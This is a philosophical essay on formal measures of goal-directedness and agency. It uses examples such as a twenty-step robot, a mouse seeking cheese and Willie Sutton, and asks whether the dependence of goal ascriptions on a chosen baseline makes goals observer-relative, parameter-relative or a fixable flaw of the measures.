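Pr(π | sparse) / Pr(π | random) = [ Pr(π | sparse) / Pr(π | dense) ] × [ Pr(π | dense) / Pr(π | random) ]

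Each factor is a legitimate score against its own baseline, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. The reason for preferring one to another here is numerical convenience. However, G doesn't identify which goal a policy pursues, so changing the baseline can only change the degree of goal-directedness.

### Changing the world instead of the policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does. The method could therefore classify a rock as an agent if it is the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is optimal for stopping the flow of water. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

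In their example, another mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent, so it goes right. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.

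A further intervention shows whether the mouse's goal is cheese or position. The experimenter can hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then change how slippery the ice is. A mouse that cares only about cheese has no reason to respond, because its position no longer affects how much cheese it gets. If the mouse doesn't respond, cheese is the goal and position is only a means to it. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such interventions to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They prove that the algorithm is correct assuming, among other things, that every agent adapts optimally to every intervention.

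The test compares what one system does in this world with what it would do in others, so it needs no distribution over alternative policies. The experimenter still has to make some choices, and they affect the answer in different ways.

Tests that look for agency in how a system responds to interventions depend on which interventions are tried. Going right is better for a mouse as long as the cheese is more likely to be on the right than on the left. An experimenter who only tried putting the cheese on the right with probabilities between 0.6 and 1 would see no change in behaviour and would miss the agent. A second experimenter who tried a wider range would see the mouse respond, and both would agree on which set of trials was more informative. Disagreements about baselines are harder to resolve in this way. We could average two baselines, but we would also have to choose the weights.

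Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the system begins and ends. If someone replaced the heater in a room with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. These verdicts are about different systems, so they don't contradict each other.

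The choice of variables is more troublesome. The algorithm requires a distinction between ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness that determines how position depends on choice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the theory does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. They also object that the test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas they would expect agency to be a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless bases its account of "functional agency" on this definition.

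### Every goal that fits

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) uses neither a baseline nor interventions. It assumes that we know a system's whole policy and looks for every combination of beliefs and goal that would make that policy optimal. It represents each combination as an imagined environment that sometimes produces a "success" signal, and the ascribed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment can differ from the real one, since the system might have false beliefs.

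There is always at least one such combination, and usually many. The robot that moves and then rests might be trying to reach a charger ten steps away. Or it might believe that any other sequence of actions would destroy its only chance of success. The second interpretation is another form of the contrived utility function, and a version of it exists for every deterministic policy. The formal proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

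So without a baseline, the ascription is far from unique. In standard decision theory, the utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only by simple transformations such as a change of scale, but here the interpretations can differ in character. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it captures the idea that an observer can choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to apply it. They also admit that their framework provides no way to tell which interpretations are better or more natural, which is a serious limitation. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does.

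The result also bears on Orseau and colleagues' attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour. If every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of beliefs and goal, an agent could show any deterministic behaviour. A Bayesian test can then distinguish agents from devices only if it gives most of those combinations little or no weight. In their gridworld test, Orseau and colleagues did this by allowing only four goals.

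Optimality is a comparison, because a policy is optimal only if no other policy does better. But the comparison has no weights, so a single better policy disqualifies the system, however rare that policy would be under any baseline. It also has no free parameter until McGregor and colleagues extend the framework to systems with limited memory or other constraints, which need only be optimal within a class of similarly limited policies. A driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed may do best by deciding at random whether to turn off. That makes him optimal among equally forgetful drivers, but not among drivers who can count. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind will help to separate good interpretations from bad ones. If they are right, someone will again have to choose which policies to compare the system with.

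### Which choices affect the goal

| Measure | What the system's behaviour is compared with | Can this choice change how goals rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Policies drawn from ξ | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | A class of devices | No, but the list of actions can |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Uniform choice among the listed actions | Yes, through the list |
| Xu and Rivera | Policies from another sampling method | The measure names no goal |
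| Kenton and colleagues | The same system in altered environments | The choice of variables and interventions can change which goal is found |
| McGregor and colleagues | All policies, or all within a limited class | No ranking, but the class affects which goals fit |

All six measures require us to decide first how to describe the system, including what counts as one of its actions and what lies outside it. This kind of relativity is very general and isn't special to goals. A theory of planetary motion also requires us to decide which objects to track.

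Fewer measures use a reference distribution over behaviour. The four that return a number do, because we can only put a number on how well a goal explains what a system did by comparing it with how well something else would have explained it. Of these, only Kosoy's leaves the whole distribution open and also uses it directly to rank goals. The others fix part of the distribution by convention, usually by making something uniform. This makes the choice of distribution less obvious, because it is made by deciding which actions or reward functions to list.

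A goal's rank can change with the baseline under MEG too, so a defender of the fixable-flaw reading can't dismiss baseline dependence as an oddity of Definition 1.6. The interest-relative reading can't rest on the claim that every formal account of goals needs a baseline, because the causal test identifies cheese as the mouse's goal without one. However, the test needs evidence about how the mouse would adapt, which a record of its behaviour in a single environment doesn't contain.

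## Does it follow that goals are observer-relative?

The robot that moves for ten steps and then rests for ten gets one goal under a uniform baseline and another when most baseline robots keep moving. To conclude from this that its goal depends on who is looking, we have to assume that whatever depends on a frame isn't objective. The same assumption appears in a recent disagreement about agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about such things as where the system ends and what counts as pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) objects in a footnote that agency would then belong to a perspective and could no longer be an objective feature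 of a system. Those who hold the interest-relative reading make the same assumption and accept a similar consequence for goals.

Kagan and colleagues' own proposal is a counterexample. They sort systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Only the third class can include agents. They put an ordinary on/off thermostat in the first class, but a thermostat together with a technician who retunes it after every cold night would belong in the third. Kenton and colleagues' test similarly gives a different result once the system includes the thermostat's designers. The class depends on where we draw the system's boundary, but once we have drawn it, the class is not a matter of perspective.

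### Four meanings of "observer-relative"

People who call goals observer-relative may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

| Claim | What it says | A familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are parameter-relative | A system has a definite goal only once we specify something further, such as a baseline | The velocity of a ship |
| Goals are interest-relative | The purposes of the person ascribing the goal determine the right baseline | Whether a town is "far away", for a walker or for a pilot |
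| Goals are attitude-dependent | A system has a goal only because someone treats it as having one | A banknote |
| Goals are indeterminate | No fact settles which of several goals a system has | The exact edge of a cloud |

The philosopher John Searle uses "observer-relative" to mean dependent on people's attitudes. His example in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) is a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so he calls them intrinsic. But it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. In *Social Ontology* (2006), his rough test is whether something could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon could have, but a twenty-dollar bill could not.

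Goal scores pass this test. Bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone could study them. Suppose one of them got closer to food than 999 out of 1,000 random paths would have taken it. Its g against a baseline of random paths was then about 10 bits, although nobody had chosen that baseline or done the calculation. Searle adds that something can have an observer-relative feature only if it seems to someone to have it, so an object that nobody ever regarded as money isn't money. But the utility function with the highest goal score may be one that nobody has thought of.

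Even if goals were attitude-dependent, they wouldn't be a matter of opinion. In Searle's view, whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion, but someone who denies that a genuine twenty-dollar bill is money is mistaken, even though money is attitude-dependent.

Searle thinks that all functions are attitude-dependent, and he would presumably say the same about a thermostat's goal. He argues that a function sets a standard of success and failure, which causes alone do not supply. In his view, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but calling pumping its function assumes that survival is valuable. If people valued thumping noises above all else, he says, a noisier heart would be a better heart. This argument would be no stronger or weaker if every baseline gave the same answer.

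He makes an exception for mental states. Someone's wish for coffee is an intrinsic fact about that person, whatever others think. Without this exception, we would face a regress, since one person's purposes would exist only because someone else treated that person as having them, and so on. The interest-relative reading has a milder form of the problem, because interests are themselves goals. Its defenders can exempt human interests, or they can accept that the ascriber's interests depend on the interests of whoever ascribes them. The second option isn't obviously absurd, since two people can interpret each other, but it leaves nothing fixed that could settle the baseline.

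It is also unclear whose attitudes matter. Kroes (2003) points out in *Screwdriver Philosophy* that people sometimes turn screws with a coin, but that doesn't make the coin a screwdriver. If we say that the designer's intentions decide what the object is, we have to explain why they matter more than the user's. Similarly, anyone who says that interests determine the baseline has to explain whose interests count, since a manufacturer, a householder and a researcher may have different interests in the same thermostat.

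Indeterminacy is easily confused with a lack of evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) showed that a policy can't be uniquely divided into a goal and a way of planning for it, and that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the true division. For example, a chess player who loses every game might want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. But calling one division true assumes that there is a fact about what the player wants, even if behaviour can't reveal it, whereas if goals were indeterminate, there would be no such fact.

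Baseline dependence is also different, because each baseline usually gives one best candidate. The measure leaves the goal undetermined only when candidates tie under the same baseline. For example, "move in the first half" and "rest in the second half" tie under the uniform baseline if we remove "do both" from the list.

### The argument in premises

The argument from baseline dependence to interest-relative goals has four premises:

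1. Variation: the goal that the measure ascribes to fixed behaviour changes with the baseline.
2. No anchor: nothing about the system determines which baseline is right.
3. Interests: the interests of the person ascribing the goal determine it instead.
4. Capture: the measure captures what it is to have a goal.

The conclusion is that the goal a system has depends on the interests of whoever ascribes it. But two people would ascribe different goals to the same system only if their interests led them to sufficiently different baselines. If the same goal scored best under every baseline that people's interests led them to, everyone would ascribe that goal.

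If nothing anchors the baseline, it doesn't follow that interests determine it, though people often assume so. A universal standard such as simplicity might determine it, or nothing might. Even where interests do guide the choice, they may affect only which question we ask. Nothing about the earth makes Greenwich the right place to measure longitude from. An international conference chose it in 1884, largely because most ships already used charts based on it. Shipowners' interests therefore influenced the number we give for Cape Town's longitude, but not where Cape Town is.

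Abel and colleagues argue for something like "variation" and "no anchor", although their argument is mainly about whether a system has agency and less about which goal it has. They say that any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. This principle serves as a reference point, and they call the choice of it arbitrary.

Yet they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible one. If that principle can be defended, the choice isn't arbitrary. They show that we have to choose, but not that all choices are equally good. They also mention Dennett's idea that we should ask how useful it is to explain a system by its goals. Interests could matter here, since what is useful depends on what one wants to do, but the paper doesn't develop this into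 an argument.

### Why velocity is relative but not subjective

Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100. The passenger's velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Someone standing beside the track will agree with the passenger about both numbers. The frames don't have to belong to observers either, since a suitcase rolling through an empty carriage would also have a velocity relative to the train.

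"Variation" gives us no more than this kind of relativity, even if we also grant "capture". To see why, let S(U) be the set of policies that do at least as well by U as the system does. Then

g(π|U) = −log₂ ξ(S(U))

where ξ(S(U)) is the probability that the baseline gives to the whole set. The system's policy, the utility function and the beliefs about the environment determine which policies are in the set. The baseline determines only how much probability they get. Two people who use different baselines can therefore agree on the set and work out each other's answers.

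For the twenty-step robot, they could agree on a complete list, if we consider only baselines in which robots move with the same probability at every step:

| How often the baseline robots move | Best-scoring goal |
|---|---|
| Less than about 34% of the time | Move in the first half |
| Between about 34% and 66% | Do both |
| More than about 66% | Rest in the second half |

Given the description lengths assumed earlier, this list is a fact about the robot, and it doesn't change when someone adopts a new baseline. Some comparisons also hold under every baseline. For example, every policy that does both also moves in the first half, so g for "do both" is always at least as high as g for "move in the first half". Their order can change only after we subtract the description lengths.

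The comparison with velocity isn't perfect. We can convert a velocity from one frame to another by adding or subtracting their relative velocity, but we can infer very little about the value of g under one baseline from its value under another unless we know the set S(U). People also ask what a system's goal is without mentioning a baseline, and seem to expect a single answer.

A defender of the interest-relative reading could reply that "goal" works like "far". A walker can truly say that a town 30 kilometres away is far, while a pilot starting from the same place can truly say that it isn't. Likewise, two people could agree on every goal score, yet one could be right to say that the robot's goal is to rest and the other right to deny it. This seems to me the most defensible version of the reading, but it is a claim about how people use the word "goal" and choose baselines, which the formula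 for g can't establish.

### Why a faulty thermometer is different

Seventeenth-century thermoscopes showed changes in temperature using a glass tube in which liquid rose and fell as the air in a bulb cooled and warmed. The liquid was open to the atmosphere, so its level also responded to air pressure and could change before a storm even if the room stayed equally warm. This did not make the room's temperature relative to the weather outside. Ferdinand II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, solved the problem in 1654 by sealing the tube, which produced the first sealed thermometer.

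A reading can vary because the quantity itself is relative, as velocity is, or because the instrument is flawed, as the thermoscope was. We can tell which by improving the instrument. A sealed thermometer doesn't respond to air pressure as a thermoscope does, but no improvement to a speedometer would give a car a velocity relative to nothing. "Capture" assumes that ascribed goals would still vary if we had better measures, but the fact that they vary with present measures doesn't show this.

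People could recognise the thermoscope's fault because they had other evidence of temperature, including their own sense of warmth. Sometimes we have other evidence of goals too. When we compared the strong chess program with programs that all play to win, "keep the bishops" became the best explanation of its play. Someone who reads the program's code and finds that it searches for winning moves has good reason to say that the measure identified the wrong goal. We know only the robot's behaviour, so we can't make this check. The thermoscope shows that a fixable flaw is possible, but not that goals are like temperature.

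In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle similarly distinguished a removable flaw from a deeper dependence. He argued that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. The contrived utility function is a comparable flaw, which a penalty for description length is meant to remove.

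But Searle claimed that computation would still be observer-relative under the tighter definition, because a physical state counts as a symbol only when someone assigns it that role. One can dispute this claim, but it doesn't depend on the example of the wall. The interest-relative reading needs a similar argument, one that would apply to any adequate measure of goals, not only to Definition 1.6.

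Searle also allowed that we might discover a pattern in the brain that matched a program, but he denied that such a pattern would be enough for computation. Someone could take the same view of goals, accepting every goal score as a discovery about patterns in behaviour but denying that having a goal consists in such a pattern. They would then be rejecting "capture", and baseline dependence would be a fact only about the patterns.

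### What each reading has to show

| Premise | Interest-relative reading | Fixable-flaw reading |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Must hold for every adequate measure | Holds only for flawed measures |
| No anchor | Must be true | False if facts about the system select a baseline |
| Interests | Must be true | False if those facts or a universal standard select a baseline |
| Capture | Must be true of a measure that varies | False of the measures that vary |

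The interest-relative reading needs all four premises. Its supporters have to find two people who have overlooked no relevant facts but still ascribe different goals, because their different purposes give them good reason to use different baselines. Preferring one baseline because it makes the calculation easier wouldn't be enough.

The fixable-flaw reading requires only one of the premises to be false, but its supporters also have to supply the fix. They could derive a baseline from facts about the system, such as how it was trained, or defend a simplicity baseline for all systems. They could also replace the measure with one that needs no baseline, provided the new measure identifies goals correctly.

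Both readings could fail. If neither the system, a universal standard, nor people's interests select a baseline, goals may simply be parameter-relative. We could then state a system's goal for each baseline, but there would be no further fact about which was its real goal.

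## Does the choice of baseline reflect the observer's interests?

The interest-relative reading requires people who know the same facts but have good reason to make different comparisons. Philosophers of explanation have described people much like this, and argue that whether an answer to a "why" question is good depends on what the questioner is comparing.

### Why Willie Sutton robbed banks

In a well-known story, someone asked Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s, why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel (1981), in *Forms of explanation*, uses a version in which the questioner is a priest. The story is apocryphal, as *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a philosopher's essay on scientific explanation, points out, but it still shows how two people can understand the same question differently. The priest wanted to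 know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of corner shops.

Garfinkel and another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, independently argued that asking why something happened always means asking why it happened rather than certain alternatives, which van Fraassen calls the contrast class. His account also includes a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. For example, a doctor may explain a death in a car crash by loss of blood, while a mechanic may explain it by faulty brakes.

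The contrast class can even determine whether a question has an answer. Van Fraassen discusses a mayor with paresis, a disease that develops in only some people with untreated syphilis. If we ask why he has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had syphilis. But if the other members of his country club all had syphilis too, we have no answer when we ask why he has paresis and they don't.

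A baseline plays a similar part in a measure of goals. Suppose Sutton has two candidate goals, "live outside the law" and "make money", and each takes 4 bits to describe (all numbers here are invented). The priest compares him with the town's residents. Only one in 1,024 of them robs anybody, but one in four makes at least as much money as he does. A detective compares him with other robbers. They all live outside the law, but only one in 256 makes at least as much money as he does.

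| Baseline | "Live outside the law": g | Goal score | "Make money": g | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's residents | 10 | **6** | 2 | −2 |
| Other robbers | 0 | −4 | 8 | **4** |

The correspondence isn't exact, because a contrast class only lists alternatives, while a baseline also gives each one a probability. But the priest and the detective both have good reason for their choice, though they may know exactly the same facts about Sutton. The priest hopes to reform him, so he needs to know what separates Sutton from law-abiding people, while the detective has to decide which buildings to guard, so she needs to know what separates him from other robbers.

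Van Fraassen also gives a reason to think that more knowledge wouldn't lead observers to choose the same baseline. He rejects the idea that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of every event, of which ours are fragments. Such a being would never ask a "why" question if it had no particular interests, and if it had interests, its questions would depend on context, as ours do. By analogy, someone who knew Sutton's goal scores under every baseline would still need a reason to choose one baseline.

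The priest and the detective don't disagree, however. Sutton can be indifferent to the law and also want money, and both could be true of him before anyone asked. Their purposes affect which fact is worth mentioning. On van Fraassen's account too, context can select only among factors that science already counts as relevant. So in contrastive explanation the goal we cite depends on our interests, but it doesn't follow that Sutton's goals do. The two rows of the table conflict only if we assume that the highest-scoring goal is his only one.

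A defender of the interest-relative reading could reply that we know independently that people have desires, whereas we know only the twenty-step robot's behaviour. There may be nothing inside the robot for a contrast to select, in which case ascribing a goal to it just describes how it differs from other robots. This is a reasonable view of a very simple system, but it relies on the "capture" premise, that having a goal consists in what the measure detects. The story about Sutton can't support that premise. It is easy to understand because he has desires whether or not anyone compares him with other people.

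### Jones, Brown and Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes two observers who really disagree, since they make different predictions. He begins with printed rectangles, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, so the rectangle shows five black bars. A computer then adds random errors.

Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Black bars, except at the following dots" takes far fewer if there are only a few errors. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". We see the bars easily, but if someone wrote the same data in base 16, the pattern would still be there even though we would probably see only a jumble.

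This test has a fixed baseline. The full list takes 900 bits for any rectangle, which amounts to treating all 2⁹⁰⁰ rectangles as equally likely. Observers do make a choice, but it is between patterns that pass the test.

Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bars and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work.

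If Jones's rule gets a quarter of 900 dots wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits. Listing Brown's exceptions takes about 260. Brown therefore has the shorter description overall unless his rule takes at least 470 bits more to state than Jones's does. But Dennett doesn't say that we must use the shortest description. A bettor's interests may also include how long the calculations take and how costly the mistakes are.

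The goal score involves a similar choice of how much to penalize each bit of a goal's description. If we subtracted two bits instead of one for each bit of description, "do both" would fall from first place to last among the robot's three candidate goals under the uniform baseline. People's interests could therefore affect which goal they ascribe even if everyone used the same baseline.

Dennett then imagines that Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree on most points, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, that doesn't necessarily show that Brown understood her better. Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Suppose each of them wins some of the bets where they differ, and neither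 can find any pattern in the results that would improve his account. Dennett concludes that the patterns they describe are equally real, that no deeper fact determines which describes Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice would be "up to the observer".

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this makes the disagreement look too trivial, since people who use different temperature scales never make different predictions. Davidson's comparison fits baseline dependence better when we know a system's whole policy, because everyone then agrees about what the system will do. When we have only a partial record, people who attribute different goals to the system can make different predictions, as Dennett says rival interpreters can. Someone who thinks the robot's goal is to do both will expect it to move at the start of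 its next run, while someone who thinks its goal is to rest in the second half has no particular reason to expect that.

Dennett regards the patterns as real because people can win bets with them. He says that people have got rich by selling the patterns that astrologers see, but never by betting on them. He also thinks that an interpretation can be wrong. If Jones could save his account only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets in her gun for chocolates wrapped in foil, he should give it up.

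Dennett's view doesn't make goals attitude-dependent, because the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Ella's case mainly supports indeterminacy. An observer's interests can settle which interpretation to use, but they don't make that interpretation the correct account of what Ella wants. The interest-relative reading needs the stronger claim that the observer's purposes determine the right baseline.

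Ella's case is also imaginary. Dennett argues that such a stalemate could last but offers no actual example. We also wouldn't necessarily learn more about her desires from better predictions. Suppose a third bettor takes the average of the probabilities that Jones and Brown give to each possible series of events. She will always give the actual series at least half the probability that the more successful of the two gave it. She can therefore bet almost as well as the better interpreter without any opinion about what Ella wants.

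### The four parts of a reference frame

Abel and colleagues go through the conditions for agency one at a time to argue that agency depends on a reference frame. They base the conditions largely on a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs. The reference frame contains one commitment for each condition. Their main example is a thermostat, and we could describe both its boundary and its goal in more than one way.

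An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the problem of boundaries. When a person wields a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. The best policy may differ depending on which boundary we choose. But different boundaries define different systems, so this is only parameter-relativity. In Bohr's example, the answer also depends on what the person is doing with the stick, which is a fact about the person, not the observer.

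A bird that flaps its wings meets the second condition because it is the source of its own movement, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't meet it. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something meets this condition depends on the choice of variables, because Kenton and colleagues' causal test sometimes gives opposite answers for two plausible lists of variables. The answer again depends on a parameter, but people with very different purposes may agree that one list is better if the other omits something that affects the outcome.

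The third condition is the most relevant to our question. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. In Kosoy's measure, the baseline and the complexity penalty are meant to exclude goals like these. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that interventions can narrow the choice of goals. If we turned the dial to 18, a working thermostat would respond and the broken one wouldn't, so they can't both have the goal of matching the dial. But the broken one would still fit the goal "20 degrees, whatever the dial setting", so interventions alone can't exclude every goal of this kind.

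Adaptivity depends on what we count as a change. The thermostat is adaptive if it only has to give different outputs for different inputs, but not if it has to change its rule, because it always responds to a cold room in the same way. Abel and colleagues treat these as two frames, but they may just be two meanings of "adaptive". Everyone can agree that the thermostat is adaptive in the first sense and not in the second.

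If we can choose the four commitments separately, a system that meets each condition under some commitment will meet them all under some frame. So the thermostat may be an agent in one frame and not in another. But if the wall isn't the source of its own movement under any plausible list of variables, it isn't an agent in any frame. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends heavily on which commitments are plausible. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

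Their argument supports parameter-relativity more than interest-relativity. They call the commitments arbitrary, but we could make an arbitrary choice by tossing a coin, without consulting anyone's interests. Agency would be interest-relative only if someone's purposes made one frame the right one. Their suggestion that we might choose frames for their predictive power doesn't show this either, because people with different purposes can measure the same predictive power, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Interests would matter if usefulness also included the effort of making the predictions, as it does for Jones.

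### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, independently of our purposes. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it. If agency is a natural kind, people with different purposes should be able to agree on which systems are agents.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that agency is a genuine kind whose one essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. An agent can represent what would happen if it acted differently. The kind is functional because membership depends on what a system can do, so both animals and machines can belong to it. An ordinary thermostat presumably can't, since it has no model of what would happen if it left the heating off.

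Others look for agency in how a system maintains itself. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes what it calls the most widely used formulation of this view. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so. Its norms must come from its own conditions of existence, and it must actively regulate its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and a colleague applied these conditions and concluded that large language models are not agents.

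Abel and colleagues use much the same conditions but let the observer draw the boundary, so part of the dependence they find comes from how they interpret the definition. On the stricter version, a cell that builds its own membrane has a boundary whatever we decide. We would still need to agree on what counts as a system making its own boundary, and we would have to accept that a chess program has no norms of its own, and so perhaps no goals.

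*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks inside the system. It objects that some existing accounts may interpret agency differently depending on the level of agency the observer assumes. It considers "agent determinism", which tries to explain how a system initiates its own actions, more promising than the intentional stance.

On the other side, Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property we can locate or measure in an individual. They add that whether something has agency can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. This view is closer to attitude-dependence than to interest-relativity, since it makes agency resemble the value of a banknote.

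Timaite and Castelle add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their AI models are agents, because this could shift blame away from the developers. That incentive would explain why a company calls its product an agent, but it wouldn't give anyone else a good reason to agree. The interest-relative reading requires a purpose that justifies the choice of baseline, and a wish to avoid blame doesn't justify it.

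The essay *a phylogeny of agents* describes how disciplines see an ant colony as different kinds of agent, and asks which kind it really is. The descriptions may all be accurate, since a colony can have many properties and each discipline studies some of them. The colony's agency would depend on the discipline only if the descriptions conflicted.

There is also a position between gold and weeds. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on evaluating artificial general intelligence, applies the idea of a homeostatic property cluster to intelligence. Such a cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. Biological species are the usual example. Shared ancestry and reproduction keep the members of a species alike, but hybrids blur the boundaries. Agency could have a similar structure. Cats would then be agents for everyone, while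 interests might affect whether we call thermostats agents.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes a test that could help to decide between these views. Under this test, an account of agency in biology must give agency a place among the causes at work in an organism and show that explanations need it. If agency met both requirements, it would be more than a convenient way of talking about organisms.

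Even if everyone accepted that a mouse is an agent, they might still disagree about its goals, such as whether it wants cheese or wants to reach a particular position. Davoody Beni's criterion may help more than the others, because a system that models the outcomes of its possible actions represents some alternatives to what it does. Those alternatives don't depend on who is studying the system. If we could find them, they might provide a contrast class that nobody outside the system had to choose.

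### Bad baselines and agreed ones

Some baselines are bad whatever the observer's interests. If the baseline consists entirely of copies of Sutton, every policy in it does as well as his under any utility function. Every goal then has a g of 0, so neither the priest nor the detective learns anything. Ruling out such baselines still leaves open which of the others is right.

Garfinkel thought that some contrasts are better than others because they reveal stable causal relations. Whether Sutton robbed a bank at 10.04 or 10.05 might depend on a single traffic light, whereas his preference for banks over shops would survive many changes to his day. We could require the same stability of a baseline. This requirement would count against comparing the twenty-step robot with robots that move 65 per cent of the time, because a slightly higher figure changes the best-scoring goal. But stability alone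 doesn't select a baseline, since baselines of 90 per cent moving and 90 per cent resting are both far from any such threshold and give different goals.

A stronger objection is that people with different interests agree once they state their baselines. If the priest adopts the detective's baseline while still hoping to reform Sutton, he gets the detective's scores, so his purpose mattered only because it led him to a different baseline.

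The defender can accept this and say that a person's purpose still makes one baseline correct. But if the detective mistakenly compares Sutton with the town's residents, she will find that he differs from them in living outside the law, which is true but doesn't help her decide which buildings to guard. This suggests that interests determine which comparison is worth making rather than which is correct, and it leaves the defender relying on a claim about how people use the word "goal".

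The observer's interests determine only part of the baseline. Suppose a second detective has the same purpose and also compares Sutton with other robbers, but believes that one in four of them makes as much money as Sutton does. "Make money" then scores −2 for him and 4 for his colleague. Their purposes can't explain this difference, but they can resolve it by checking how much other robbers steal. The detectives' purpose determines which population they compare Sutton with, while the probabilities depend on facts about that population. For the twenty-step robot, we may have no population from which to get those probabilities.

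## Can a universal simplicity baseline remove the dependence?

Nobody has a population of robots similar to the twenty-step robot from which to estimate a baseline. A simplicity baseline doesn't need one, because the probability it gives a policy depends on how short the policy's description is. The priest, the detective and someone with no interest in robbers could all use it. If it also gave stable answers, it would be the universal standard that the fixable-flaw reading needs.

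We can build such a baseline by feeding a universal computer coin tosses as its program and treating the policy it outputs as a draw from ξ. The tosses match the shortest program for π with probability 2^(−K(π)). Other programs may produce the same policy, so ξ(π) is at least 2^(−K(π)).

### A cap on every goal

Since g can never exceed −log₂ ξ(π), a simplicity baseline gives

g(π|U) ≤ K(π)

goal score ≤ K(π) − K(U)

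A goal that takes more bits to describe than the whole policy therefore has a negative score. The contrived function can't get a higher score by being short, because a small program can recover the policy from it by finding which action it rewards at each step.

Under a uniform baseline, the contrived function scored about 2,600 bits higher than the real goal of a careless system. That system's goal took 50 bits to describe and its policy took 300, so a simplicity baseline cuts the contrived function's g from 10,000 to at most 300. The real goal's score now depends on how easily short programs can match the system. If the shortest program that does as well has 150 bits, and longer ones add little probability, the real goal scores about 100. But if a crude 60-bit rule makes as few mistakes, the real goal scores at most 10.

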